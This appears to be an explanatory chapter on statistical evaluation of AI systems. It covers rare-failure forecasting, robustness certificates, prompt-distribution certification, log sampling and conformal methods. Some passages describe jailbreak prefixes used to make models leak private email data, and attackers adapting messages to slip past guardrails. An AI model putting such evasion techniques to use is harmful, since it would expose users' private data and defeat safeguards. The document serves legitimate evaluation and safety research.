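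Her results also support using benchmarks for common harms. AdvBench is large enough for every standard in the table's first row. Kaur adds that when the higher harm rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs on 520 prompts, so a single one is also evidence for the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375, and the clean result is stronger evidence only when that rate is above about 1 in 750.

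The sample sizes depend on the prompts being independent and on an assumed harm rate. Prompts written from one template are not independent, so a clean result on them is less informative. Kaur assumes the harm rate because published estimates are scarce, and a tester who doesn't know the rate can't tell which row of the table to use. The tester can still report an upper bound on the rate without assuming a value for it. For 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

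### Small rates and large numbers of users

Whether a rate of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable depends partly on how many people use the system. For a shop that receives 500 messages a day, it means one failure about every 200 days. For an assistant that answers ten million requests a day, the expected number of failures is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 per day

If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so most days would have between 80 and 120 failures. But a random test of 10,000 requests would have a 90% chance of finding none.

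To reduce the expected number of failures to one a day, the company needs a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million clean tests to certify. To be 95% sure of getting through one more day without any failures, a tester with no prior opinion about the failure rate needs 190 million clean requests, or 19 days' worth, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

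A test records each output only as a success or a failure, but a language model's probabilities contain more information. Two prompts may both produce acceptable answers in a test even if the probability of a harmful answer is one in a thousand for the first and one in a trillion for the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that a test is too small to show.

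A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behavior. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or calculate it from the model's token probabilities if the behavior is a specific piece of text. The forecast then depends on how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 moves the exponent a quarter of the way to zero, from −8 to −6, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase moves it a quarter of the remaining way. The highest probability should then be around 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000, among 10,000 prompts, and around 1 in 2,400 among 100,000.

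Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts with higher scores. They justify this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. They assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line when plotted this way.

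To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. 34% of the forecasts were too low.

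Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. When they forecast how many prompts would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of 6 to 7 on average, and the normal distribution by a factor of 2,000 or more. Both methods used the same test results and differed only in their assumptions about the part of the distribution that the test had not reached.

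Even the better assumption can fail. For example, the assistant might always reveal an address when a message contains a certain obsolete order code. If one message in 50,000 contains the code, a test of 1,000 messages probably won't include it. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary messages and provide no information about the order code. The method also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so their forecasts have no confidence level. The forecasts are useful as a warning but don't provide a guarantee.

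Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem whose answers they could check precisely. They specified distributions of random text and estimated how often a small model would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. They ran each model on more than four billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no cases.

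One of their approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output. It oversamples these inputs and uses weights to correct for the oversampling, as in the unequal-probability sampling of digits. The estimate is correct on average, provided the search can reach every kind of input that causes the output. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero.

The other approach uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities, and does not need to find a single case. The best version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates in the experiments, but both approaches did better than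 ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize both approaches. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust such estimates before scoring them, but a tester would not have those probabilities in practice. The activation method makes its two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, and this dependence mostly led to overestimates for rare events.

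Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the rare event's probability in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for example, can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, which is high enough to sample. Their method samples activations from a distribution fitted to the real ones, so its accuracy depends on how good the fit is. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than the older activation method on two of three small models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

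All these experiments used models with one to four layers and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or a series of actions. Their methods also need a precisely specified distribution of inputs, which the shop doesn't have for its customers' messages.

### An attacker does not choose at random

The failures considered so far happen by chance, when a customer writes a message that the assistant handles badly. An attacker looks for such messages on purpose. The guarantee limits the share of the population on which the system fails, but an attacker needs only one failing input. If one input always causes the failure, the worst-case failure rate is 100%, however low the average rate is.

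Someone sending ordinary messages at random would need about a million attempts on average to cause a one-in-a-million failure, but an attacker who adjusts each message based on the previous replies may need far fewer. The attacker can then repeat or publish the message that worked, so an input that almost never appeared in ordinary traffic can become common. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about very rare outputs.

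The failure rate in use is at most the tested failure rate multiplied by M, the largest factor by which any prompt's frequency can rise between test and use. But an attacker can send the same prompt every time, even one that makes up only one in 10³⁰ ordinary messages. M would then have to be 10³⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

Testers can also search for failures before release by hiring people or using programs to attack the system. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, however many random tests the system has passed, but it does not show how often customers will cause that failure. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place.

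Kaur extends her calculation to unsuccessful attacks, which can also count as evidence. The likelihood ratio now depends on how often this kind of attack succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. In her hypothetical example, these rates are 90% and 10%, so one failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much. If the rates were 90% and 85%, even five failed attacks together would provide less evidence than the single failed attack in her example.

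To estimate the first rate, testers need to try the attack on a model that they know is unsafe and count only independent attempts. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, that counts as one attempt. To make another independent attempt, the expert has to start again without using what the first one revealed.

Repeated attack attempts can even support an ordinary confidence bound. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to attempts by people with the same skills, time and tools as the testers. It does not cover real attackers, who may have more of each and can learn from one another's successes.

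### Robustness certificates for classifiers

Fixed classifiers have the same weakness, since someone can deliberately change a few pixels of a digit to make the postcode reader misread it. One response is to estimate the share of small changes that would make the network switch its answer. Wu and Hilton mention an earlier method by Webb and colleagues that estimates very small probabilities for image networks. Like importance sampling, it has to find failing inputs to work. A low estimate is more reassuring about random damage, such as specks of dirt on the camera, than about an attacker, who can search for the one harmful change among billions of harmless ones.

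A technique called randomized smoothing gives a stronger result by changing the classifier. To read a digit, the new classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the network chooses most often. A slightly altered picture produces almost the same collection of noisy copies as the original, so the vote can't change much. If the network chooses the leading label with probability q, and q is more than one half, no change smaller than

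R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

The classifier can bound q by sampling, though it can't calculate q exactly. Suppose the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies as a 7. By the exact bound, q is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives an R of about 2.75σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, R is about 0.69. An attacker could then change every pixel of a 20 by 20 picture by 0.03, in any pattern, without changing the answer. Increasing the sample to 10,000 copies that all agree raises R by only a quarter.

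This guarantee covers the worst small change even though it comes from a random sample. This is possible because the tester samples noise rather than mail or attacks. The tester chooses the distribution of the noise, so it is known exactly, and can draw from it as often as necessary.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still be easy to fool. It covers one picture at a time, and only changes no larger than R. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier labels a barred 7 as a 4, a certificate can guarantee that it will keep doing so after any small change. The noise can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

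The method also requires a way to measure the size of a change so that small changes don't affect the correct answer. For pictures, a slight change in brightness usually meets this requirement. For text, such a measure is much harder to find, because adding the word "not" to a customer's message can reverse the request.

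## Certifying a language model on a specified set of prompts

Just as a tester chooses the noise in randomized smoothing, a tester can choose the prompts for a language model. This means specifying a set of prompts, assigning each a frequency, and sampling at random according to those frequencies. The binomial bound then applies to the model, but the guarantee is narrower than the shop's managers might like and easy to misread.

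### A language model as a fixed classifier

The shop can get such a guarantee most easily if its language model sorts messages instead of answering them. The software puts each message into a fixed template with an instruction to label it "delivery", "returns" or "other". It then picks the label whose first token the model gives the highest probability. As long as nobody changes the weights, the template or the list of labels, this is a fixed classifier. The shop can draw test messages at random from a stored collection, such as last month's inbox, and a clerk can give the correct label for each one.

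Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, compared seven ways of drawing such a sample. Their classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model already trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, so it needed no template. They used three collections of labelled reviews, containing 1,821, 3,000 and 50,000 reviews, on which the model's true accuracy was 92.3%, 89.9% and 89.0%. They drew samples of 50 to 800 reviews with each method, repeated each test 30 times, and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy.

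Simple random sampling was among the best ways to estimate accuracy and among the worst ways to find mistakes, as it was for the digit and photograph classifiers in *DeepSample*, from which the study adapted its methods. The table gives the average number of mislabelled reviews in a sample of 200 when the other methods used the model's confidence score to choose reviews.

| Sampling method | 1,821 reviews | 3,000 reviews | 50,000 reviews |
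|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 16.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 |
| Stratified | 70.0 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Unequal probability | 85.3 | 74.5 | 78.8 |

Stratified sampling gave clearly the worst estimates of accuracy. It probably used so many labels on reviews where the model was unsure that too few were left to measure errors among the rest.

The mistake counts for unequal-probability sampling include repeats, because the method can draw the same review more than once. With 800 labels, it found an average of 350 mistakes in the smallest collection, which contains only about 141 mislabelled reviews, so most of the 350 must be repeats. A developer who wants new failures to learn from would get far fewer than 350.

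Suppose a simple random sample of 200 reviews from the largest collection contains 22 mistakes. The exact bound then gives 95% confidence that the model labels at least about 85% of the 50,000 stored reviews correctly. This bound applies only to the stored reviews, not to reviews of kettles or next year's film reviews, so it doesn't show that the model is 85% accurate at judging opinions in general. It also doesn't measure how well a language model would reply to an unhappy reviewer.

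Some companies use a language model as a guardrail that labels messages as attacks or harmless before they reach another system. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the share of attacks that such a guardrail misses. Only the examples that are attacks count towards this bound, just as only patients with the disease counted towards sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial. The method uses one part of the labelled examples to generate candidate instructions for the guardrail, a second to choose among them and calculate the bound, and a third for a final check.

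If the tester uses the same examples to choose the instructions and to calculate the bound, the bound has to account for that selection. Suppose a guardrail misses 10 of 1,000 attacks. If its instructions were fixed in advance, its miss rate is at most about 1.7% with 95% confidence. If the tester picked the best of 20 sets of instructions on those same attacks, the union bound raises the limit to about 2.2%.

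The paper assumes that the malicious examples are independent draws from a distribution of attacks. This can be true of a stored collection, and the 2.2% then applies to that collection. The 2.2% isn't the chance that the next real attack will get through, because attackers can adapt their messages to the guardrail.

### Prompts from a random generator

A tester without an existing set of inputs can write a program that generates prompts at random. The population is then every prompt the program can produce, weighted by its probability of being generated. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) used this approach in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* to test whether models can answer questions from texts supplied in the prompt.

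They built their prompts from knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. Each node stands for something such as a person, a drug or a disease, and each link stands for a relation between two of these things. Each node also has a list of alternative names and a short text. One graph, PrimeKG, covers medicine. The other, Wikidata5m, covers general knowledge and takes its texts from Wikipedia. For Wikidata5m, the program generates and scores one prompt as follows.

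1. It starts at a fixed node and picks a path length from 2 to 5, with equal probability.
2. It follows randomly chosen links for that length, for example from a film to its director and on to the director's place of birth. The last node is the correct answer.
3. It writes a question that names the starting node and the relations, but not the nodes in between. It picks each name at random from the alternatives in the graph.
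4. It adds the texts that the model needs to find the answer. In a harder version, it also shuffles this information and adds a distractor, a text about something that a model could mistake for the next step on the path.
5. It lists several possible answers, only one of which is correct.
6. It sends the prompt to the model and checks by matching text whether the reply gives the correct option.

Chaudhary and colleagues call the rules for one starting node a specification. For each specification they drew 250 prompts and calculated the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer, which took 10 to 20 minutes per model. This design meets the conditions of the classical guarantee. The tester knows the population of prompts, having defined it, the program draws from it independently, and the multiple-choice format leaves little doubt about which replies are correct. The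 researchers only needed to send prompts and read replies, so they could also test models whose weights are secret.

The table gives some of their results, averaged over all the specifications for each graph. In the fixed test, included for comparison, they asked each model 50 questions per specification, without distractors, shuffling or alternative names.

| Model | Wikidata5m, fixed test | Wikidata5m, no distractors | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG, distractors |
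|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% | 75–85% |
| Llama (11B) | 61% | 50–63% | 33–45% | 84–92% |
| Llama (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% | 39–52% |

Newer models have long since replaced these, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a model.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue for their method partly on the grounds that ordinary test sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, but 250 prompts are also a tiny fraction of what the program can generate. The intervals are valid because the program draws the prompts at random. Chaudhary and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks inflate performance, since the fixed test's scores were close to or above the upper ends of the intervals. The comparison doesn't establish this, because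 the fixed test was easier by design and most of its scores in the table are inside the intervals for prompts without distractors.

The distractors had a larger effect than the sampling error. They lowered GPT-4o's interval on Wikidata5m by 15 to 18 points, and they could also change which model scored higher. On the fixed medical test, Phi-3 scored 98% and Llama (11B) 97%, but with distractors Llama was ahead by roughly 8 points. The certified bounds therefore depend largely on the specification, and a certificate reported without it is incomplete.

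In the table, GPT-4o's 62% on Wikidata5m is the average of 50 lower bounds, one for each starting node. It isn't a lower bound for any particular node, and the model's accuracy might be 40% from one and 90% from another. It is also much too cautious as a bound on average accuracy across all 50 nodes, because the 50 samples together contain 12,500 prompts, enough to measure that average to within about one percentage point. Neither the 62% nor the average accuracy applies to Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers took their starting nodes from the most densely connected parts of the graph.

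A certificate of this kind bounds the probability that the model correctly answers a prompt drawn at random from the distribution. The researchers write "any" prompt, which could be misread as a guarantee that the model has at least a 62% chance of answering every prompt correctly. The model may fail every time on some prompts.

The name of the tested skill can also mislead. A later paper, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), describes a certificate for prompts built from knowledge graphs in the same way, but calls the skill reading comprehension instead of knowledge comprehension. Under either name, the interval bounds how often a model answers these generated questions correctly.

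### Medicine, bias and private data

*Lumos* (2025) sets out a range of claims in this form. In one specification, based on PrimeKG, a program picks a drug at random, then a disease the drug treats and another for which it is contraindicated, meaning patients with that disease should not take it. The model has to name the drug. The specification calls for 1,000 prompts, which makes the interval about half as wide as it would be with 250.

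The frequencies in such a specification matter as much as the questions. If the program picks every drug equally often, one that doctors prescribe once a year counts as much as paracetamol. The result could then differ greatly from the model's accuracy on the questions pharmacists ask, even if the graph contains no errors.

Testers can also specify distributions of prompts to look for unwanted behavior. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) study differences in a model's responses about different demographic groups in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. For example, a tester might ask the same question about the career prospects of a man and of a woman. In each trial, a program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set, and the outcome is whether the responses, taken together, are biased. The certificate bounds how often a random prefix leads to a biased set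 of responses.

In an early version of this work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), the program keeps drawing prefixes until the lower bound rises above a chosen threshold or the upper bound falls below it, then certifies the model as biased or unbiased. This procedure needs bounds designed for repeated checking, as in Wald's test. The word "unbiased" also overstates the result, since with a threshold of 5%, a model could be certified as unbiased while giving biased responses after 4% of random prefixes.

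*Lumos* also includes a test of whether a model reveals private information. The prompts come from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A program adds a jailbreak before each prompt, which is text meant to make the model ignore its safeguards. The program assembles this text partly from randomly chosen pieces.

Bad results on such a test are more informative than good ones. If random prefixes make a model leak private data in 30% of trials, an attacker needs no skill to make it leak, but an attacker can still search for a prefix that works even when none of the random ones do.

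*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the Clopper-Pearson interval because its lower bound on the probability of harm is zero when a sample contains no harmful outputs. This is a problem for someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous, since it can take a very large sample to find one harmful output, but a safety guarantee relies on the upper bound.

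### Simulated conversations

A specification can cover conversations if each trial is a whole conversation. For the shop's assistant, a program could draw a product, a problem and a customer's level of patience at random, write the customer's first message, and then respond to each of the assistant's replies. The simulated customer reacts to the assistant under test, which the customer in a replayed conversation cannot do. The conversations are independent, so the binomial formula applies to the share of them that end well.

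The clerks would have to grade complete conversations, which takes longer than grading single replies. Suppose they check 300 and find no wrongly settled refund. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the assistant settles refunds wrongly in fewer than about 1% of conversations with this simulated customer. The bound may not hold for real customers, who may argue for longer, change the subject or send a photograph. If another language model plays the customer, its weights and instructions are part of the specification, and the certificate no longer applies if either changes.

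### Random changes to stored prompts

Testers can also make random changes to stored examples. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues did this in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026), using three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights as classifiers. In one set of tests they changed the layout of each prompt, and in another they added typing errors, markup and invisible characters. The changes would not affect how a person read the prompts, but they often changed the models' answers.

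Their certificate has two stages. The first concerns a single example and uses its margin, a measure of how far the correct label is ahead of the others in the model's internal calculation. If the margin is large compared with the shifts that the random changes usually cause, the model will label at least a share 1 − φ of the changed versions correctly. The second stage extends this to new examples. If s of m randomly drawn examples pass the first stage, then with confidence 1 − ψ,

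accuracy on changed prompts ≥ (1 − φ) × (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)))

The square root is a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The researchers set φ to 10% and ψ to 5% and used 30 examples per task (m = 30), which makes the square root about 0.25. Even if all 30 examples passed, the formula would guarantee an accuracy of only 68%.

The actual guarantees were much lower. In the more favorable of two versions of the method, average guarantees for the unmodified models ranged from 0.4% to 19.0%. The highest was for Qwen-3-8B on prompts with typing errors and similar changes, but its measured accuracy on those prompts was about 80% or more on all three tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantees as conservative.

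They also found that random changes tend to shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction, so they subtracted an estimate of that shift. This correction raised the average guarantees to between 4.6% and 42.8%. It usually restored part of the accuracy lost to the changes, but it made the models somewhat worse on the original prompts. It also requires access to the weights, so the shop could not apply it to a hosted model.

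A plain random sample gives a much better bound on average accuracy. If a tester makes one random change to each of 30 random examples and the model labels all 30 correctly, the exact bound is 90.5% at the same confidence level. The two-stage certificate is more useful for identifying individual prompts that will survive most changes. In the experiments, models were almost always right on changed versions of the examples that had passed the first stage. But the researchers estimated the range of the shifts from a sample of changes, so this stage is only as reliable as those estimates.

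Calling such a model "certified robust" would be misleading without the list of changes. The certificate covers random typing errors and layouts of the kinds the researchers generated. It doesn't apply when a customer explains the same problem in different words, or when an attacker picks the worst change.

### Random samples of logged messages

Once its assistant is in service, the shop can sample real messages and replies from its own records. Suppose the assistant sent 60,000 replies in September and the shop kept them all. The clerks grade a random sample of 2,000 and find 60 wrong. With 95% confidence, at least 96.3% of the September replies were right.

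This claim is about replies that customers have already received, so the conditions are unusually easy to meet. The log is both the population and the sampling frame. The replies can no longer change, so the bound holds even if the supplier updated the model mid-month. Replies within one conversation often share the same mistake, but the trials are still almost independent if the clerks draw single replies at random from the whole log. The clerks still need a rule that determines how to score every reply.

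The result applies only to this shop's replies in September and does not guarantee accuracy in October. It is also an average over the month, so it may not describe the current assistant. If the assistant was right 99% of the time before an update and 95% of the time after it, with equal traffic in both halves of the month, the average is 97%, but customers in October will get the updated version. To measure the current model's accuracy, the shop has to sample only replies sent since the update.

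The shop can also test a new model on a random sample of logged messages before switching to it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations. The bound then covers only the new model's next reply in each logged conversation.

The log may be incomplete because some customers refuse to let the shop keep their messages, and their requests may differ from everyone else's. If a fifth of the September messages are missing, and at least 96.3% of the replies to the rest were right, the guaranteed accuracy across all customers is only 0.8 × 96.3%, or about 77%, because every missing reply might have been wrong. The true figure is probably much higher, but the sample can't establish that.

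Removing personal details from the records also makes some replies harder to grade, because a clerk who can't see the customer's address can't tell whether the assistant sent the parcel to the right place. The shop could let a few trusted employees see the full messages, but then grading would take longer. At one reply a minute, grading 2,000 replies takes about 33 hours, most of a working week every month. A machine grader can reduce that time only modestly, as the comparison of grading methods showed.

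### Kinds of request that the sample has missed

A random sample of messages can also show how much of the traffic consists of requests unlike any in the sample. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

share of traffic from unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / sample size

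Suppose the clerks sort 10,000 randomly drawn messages into kinds, such as "refund to a closed bank account" or "wrong color delivered", and 800 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is then that about 8% of the shop's traffic (800/10,000) consists of kinds that don't appear in the sample.

The reason becomes clear if the clerks draw one more message, making 10,001. The last message is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among all 10,001. Since the messages are random draws, each was equally likely to come last. The probability that the last one is of a new kind therefore equals the expected share of the 10,001 messages whose kinds appear only once. The first 10,000 messages give a good estimate of that share.

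The 8% must be spread over many rare kinds. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the traffic has less than one chance in 20,000 of being absent from 10,000 random messages, so each unseen kind almost certainly makes up less than 0.1%. There must then be at least 80 of them, and probably many more. The shop can't solve the problem by adding a few missing cases to the test.

The managers don't have to count this 8% as errors and subtract it from the assistant's accuracy. A random sample contains rare requests in roughly the right proportion, so the overall bound already allows for them. The 800 messages whose kinds appear only once can also be used to estimate how the assistant will do on kinds that the sample missed. If it answered 640 of the 800 correctly, it will probably be right about 80% of the time on those new kinds. New kinds of request that it answers wrongly would then make up about 1.6%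 of the traffic.

The estimate is more useful for claims about separate kinds of request. In this example, even if the clerks have checked the assistant on every kind they know, about one message in twelve would still belong to a kind that nobody has checked. Without the estimate, the managers might think the checks covered everything customers ask.

The estimate depends heavily on how the clerks define a kind. If the only kinds were "delivery", "returns" and "other", none would appear just once and the estimate would be zero. If every different wording counted as a separate kind, the estimate would be close to 100%. So the clerks need to choose the kinds for a practical reason, for example by grouping two messages when the same rule in the returns policy settles both.

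The Good-Turing estimate has no confidence level, but the shop can get a bound that has one by drawing a fresh sample. The clerks fix the list of kinds found in the original 10,000 messages, then draw another 1,000 and count how many are of a kind not on the list. Each message's kind is either on the list or not, so the binomial formula applies. If 80 messages are of unlisted kinds, then with 95% confidence such kinds make up at most about 9.6% of the traffic. This bound applies only to the traffic from which the clerks drew the messages.

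## Conformal methods for language model answers

The guarantees so far measure how often a system is right without changing its answers. In conformal prediction, the tester first chooses a success rate, and the system then changes what it returns to reach that rate, for example by giving several answers or leaving out doubtful parts. Dobriban traces the idea to work on tolerance regions in the 1940s, some of it by Abraham Wald, who also devised the sequential test.

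### Sets of labels for the postcode reader

For each picture, the postcode reader calculates a probability for each of the ten labels. Suppose the sorting office wants it to return a set of labels that contains the correct one 99% of the time. A clerk labels a calibration sample of 999 random digits from the mail. Each digit's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a score near 1 means that this probability was very low.

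The tester sorts the 999 scores and takes the 990th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n calibration items and an allowed failure rate of α, the threshold q is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

If k is larger than n, the sample is too small and the set must include every label. For a new digit, the tester scores each of the ten labels in the same way, and the set contains every label with a score of at most q.

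If q is 0.92, the set contains every label to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.08. When the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label 3 for a clear 3, the set contains only that label. When it assigns 0.70 to 1 and 0.25 to 7 for a smudged digit, the set contains both labels and a clerk has to decide between them.

The guarantee, known as coverage, is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

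The guarantee holds because the new digit and the 999 calibration digits are all random draws from the same mail. If no two scores are equal, the score for the new digit's correct label is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The set contains the correct label exactly when this score is among the 990 smallest, which has a probability of 99%.

The argument requires only that the 1,000 digits are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes a second ace less likely. But a calibration sample from last year's mail is not exchangeable with this year's digits if the sorting office has since changed its camera.

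### How coverage differs from accuracy

Coverage of 99% doesn't mean the network is 99% accurate. A network that guesses at random can reach 99% coverage by returning nearly all ten labels every time. A better network reaches the same coverage with smaller sets, so the size of the sets matters as much as their coverage.

The 99% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 digits, about 95% of samples would give a long-run coverage between 98.3% and 99.5%, so the tester's own threshold may well give slightly less than 99%. The earlier guarantees accounted for this variation with a separate confidence level, and conformal methods can do the same. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of future sets will contain the correct label, the tester can use the 995th smallest score, a rank calculated from the binomial formula, instead of the 990th. The higher threshold makes the sets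 larger.

### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

The postcode reader can check each of its ten labels against a threshold, but the shop's assistant has too many possible replies to check them all. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model generate answers one at a time. The program discards an answer if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

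This procedure has three thresholds, so the researchers try many combinations on a calibration sample. For each combination, they count the prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer. They then use the binomial formula to test whether that count is low enough to rule out a failure rate above the target, correcting for the number of combinations tried. With 95% confidence, the chosen thresholds keep the failure rate on new prompts at or below the target.

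Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate over 100 trials often matched the target and never exceeded it. The standard for an acceptable answer depended on the task. An X-ray report passed if a separate program found the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report, and a news summary passed if its wording overlapped enough with a human-written one.

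This guarantee leaves the user with several answers and no indication of which one is right. If each answer independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, a set would need seven answers to contain an acceptable one at least 90% of the time. A real model often repeats the same mistake, so the set may need more. The limit of 20 samples also restricts which targets are possible. If none of the 20 answers is acceptable for 15% of prompts, no choice of thresholds can reach 90%.

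On the trivia questions, scoring answers by the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by counting samples. But three different replies about a refund are still of little use to a customer with a broken kettle, so the method would suit the shop better if a clerk picked the reply to send.

### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that returns a single answer, made less specific until it is likely to be correct. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into claims. It then wrote five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score was the number of those five answers that contained it. The method removes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a new answer.

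The threshold comes from a calibration sample of answers in which people have checked every claim. Suppose one answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scores 2 is false. The threshold must be above 2 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim that scores 1. For each calibration answer, the tester finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then takes the same quantile of these thresholds as for the digits. With a target of 90%, the chance that a new answer still contains a false claim is at most 10%.

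Mohri and Hashimoto manually checked 50 answers from each of three collections because they had found many errors in earlier checks by paid online workers. The results below are approximate.

| Task | Answers without a false claim before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

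They also split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The results closely matched the targets on average, but varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

Small calibration samples are still in use. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies questions whose answers require several documents, and its 60-question experiments use 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. For a target of 95%, the formula gives a k of 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores and depends on a single question. The chance that the long-run rate falls below the target is then up to 21%. For a target of 90%, the chance of falling below the target is up to 41%. The study averages its results over 100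 splits of the same 60 questions, which reduces the effect of an unlucky split but adds no new questions.

An answer can pass the test and still be useless. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i. It got one power wrong, and so got the wrong total. The filter removed the false claims and left correct steps without a solution. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto consider an answer factual if each remaining claim is true on its own. This is a weak standard for a proof, where a true step may make no sense without the one before it. A shop's answer about returns would have a similar problem if the filter kept "you can return the kettle" and removed "within 14 days".

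An empty answer also counts as correct, since it contains no false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters when the model receives reference texts along with the question. They tested open models with 135 million to 120 billion parameters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. At high targets, the filter often left nothing useful.

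They therefore propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty, and the share of those that contain no false claims. Suppose the filter empties 60 of 100 answers and 8 of the other 40 still contain a false claim. The usual measure gives 92% because it counts empty answers as free of errors, but only 80% of the non-empty answers are. They also measure whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, which filtering can never improve because it only removes text.

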